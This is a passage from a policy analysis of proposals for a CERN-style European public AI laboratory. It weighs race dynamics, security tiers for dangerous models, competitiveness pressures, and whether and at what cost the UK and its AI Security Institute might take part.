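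A public frontier laboratory might also speed up the race to build very capable AI, since it would add another developer and American companies could use it as a reason to move faster. Petropoulos and colleagues hope the institute would instead set an example of caution and start "a race to the top". They propose safety thresholds, outside audits and a government vote before major releases.

Those safeguards would help with the institute's own models but would do little to reassure its rivals. The blueprint also says the institute should one day be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems, which is hard to distinguish from joining the race. One new laboratory that started well behind would probably not change the companies' pace much. It could have a larger effect if it published methods that made all models more capable, so the risk would depend heavily on what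 the institute chose to work on.

CERN publishes everything, but an AI institute might produce work that is too dangerous to publish, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon. Juijn and colleagues would split the institute into an open section with ordinary security, for most research, and a secure section for dangerous models and sensitive information. The secure section would be able to resist criminal gangs and most operations by leading state hackers, which is level 3 or 4 out of 5 on the scale they use, from the research organisation RAND.

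Only level 5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. A European frontier model might well become a top priority for them, and Juijn and colleagues accept that the institute may have to reach level 5 later. Secrecy would also conflict with the central role of visiting researchers in the CERN model, because visitors to the secure section could not freely take results home as physicists at CERN can. The division therefore seems workable for interpretability and testing, which can mostly stay open, but much less compatible with CERN's openness if the institute's main product is a powerful model.

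Finally, such an institute may put competitiveness ahead of safety. European leaders mostly support these plans because they want growth and less dependence on the United States. The Centre wants its institute to improve Europe's economic competitiveness "from day one", and EFAI's backers hope to create a new generation of start-ups. If a safety programme and a popular product needed the same chips, a board made up of governments that had paid billions would struggle to choose the safety programme.

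The Centre's 25% minimum is its main protection against this, and a good one because outsiders could check it. But "foundational" research includes improving models' reasoning, which helps sell them. A stricter rule would reserve money for work on dangerous abilities, deception and control, and let an outside board decide which projects qualify. EFAI could adopt such a rule before it opens. Even 10% of its computing time would be 10 million GPU-hours a year, enough for one of the middle-sized training comparisons and a great deal of work on open-weight models.

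### Whether the UK could join

The UK helped found CERN and remained a member after Brexit because CERN is not an EU institution. A treaty like the one Hoos and Irgens want could admit the UK on the same terms as France or Germany. They ask for a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries".

The Centre's plan would also admit the UK, which Petropoulos and colleagues name as a natural founding member, along with Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the secure section, while partial members could join only less sensitive work. The UK already belongs to EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, through its association with EU research programmes, so the legal obstacles look manageable. The political obstacles may be larger, because some governments would hesitate to give a non-EU country access to technology they consider strategic.

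Cost is likely to be the biggest obstacle for Britain. The UK pays roughly 15% of CERN's budget. Paying the same share of the Centre's proposed institute would cost about €1.6 billion (around £1.4 billion) a year if governments funded all of it, which is about twenty times AISI's budget. Two years of payments would exceed everything the UK has promised for public computing by 2030.

Britain would bring AISI's experience as well as money. Petropoulos and colleagues praise AISI for overcoming bureaucracy and hiring quickly, and contrast it with the EU's AI Office, which has struggled to attract senior scientists. They also want the institute to have a unit that assesses risks and handles reports of dangerous AI abilities. The unit would be separate from regulators so that companies had less reason to hide problems from it. AISI already does much of this work, so Europe could save time by partnering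 with it instead of copying it.

British membership of the institute could complicate AISI's relations with American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic share unreleased models with AISI partly because it doesn't compete with them. They might become more cautious if the British government co-owned a laboratory that competed with them. AISI could keep its testers separate from the institute, but the companies would have to trust that separation.

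The UK is not among EFAI's seven founders, but it could probably cooperate without becoming a full member, for example by lending AISI's expertise in testing or contributing time on Isambard-AI. Five million GPU-hours a year, about a tenth of what Isambard-AI could supply, would be worth €10 million at the same price. In return, the UK could ask EFAI to reserve a matching amount for safety research and to let AISI test EFAI's models before release.
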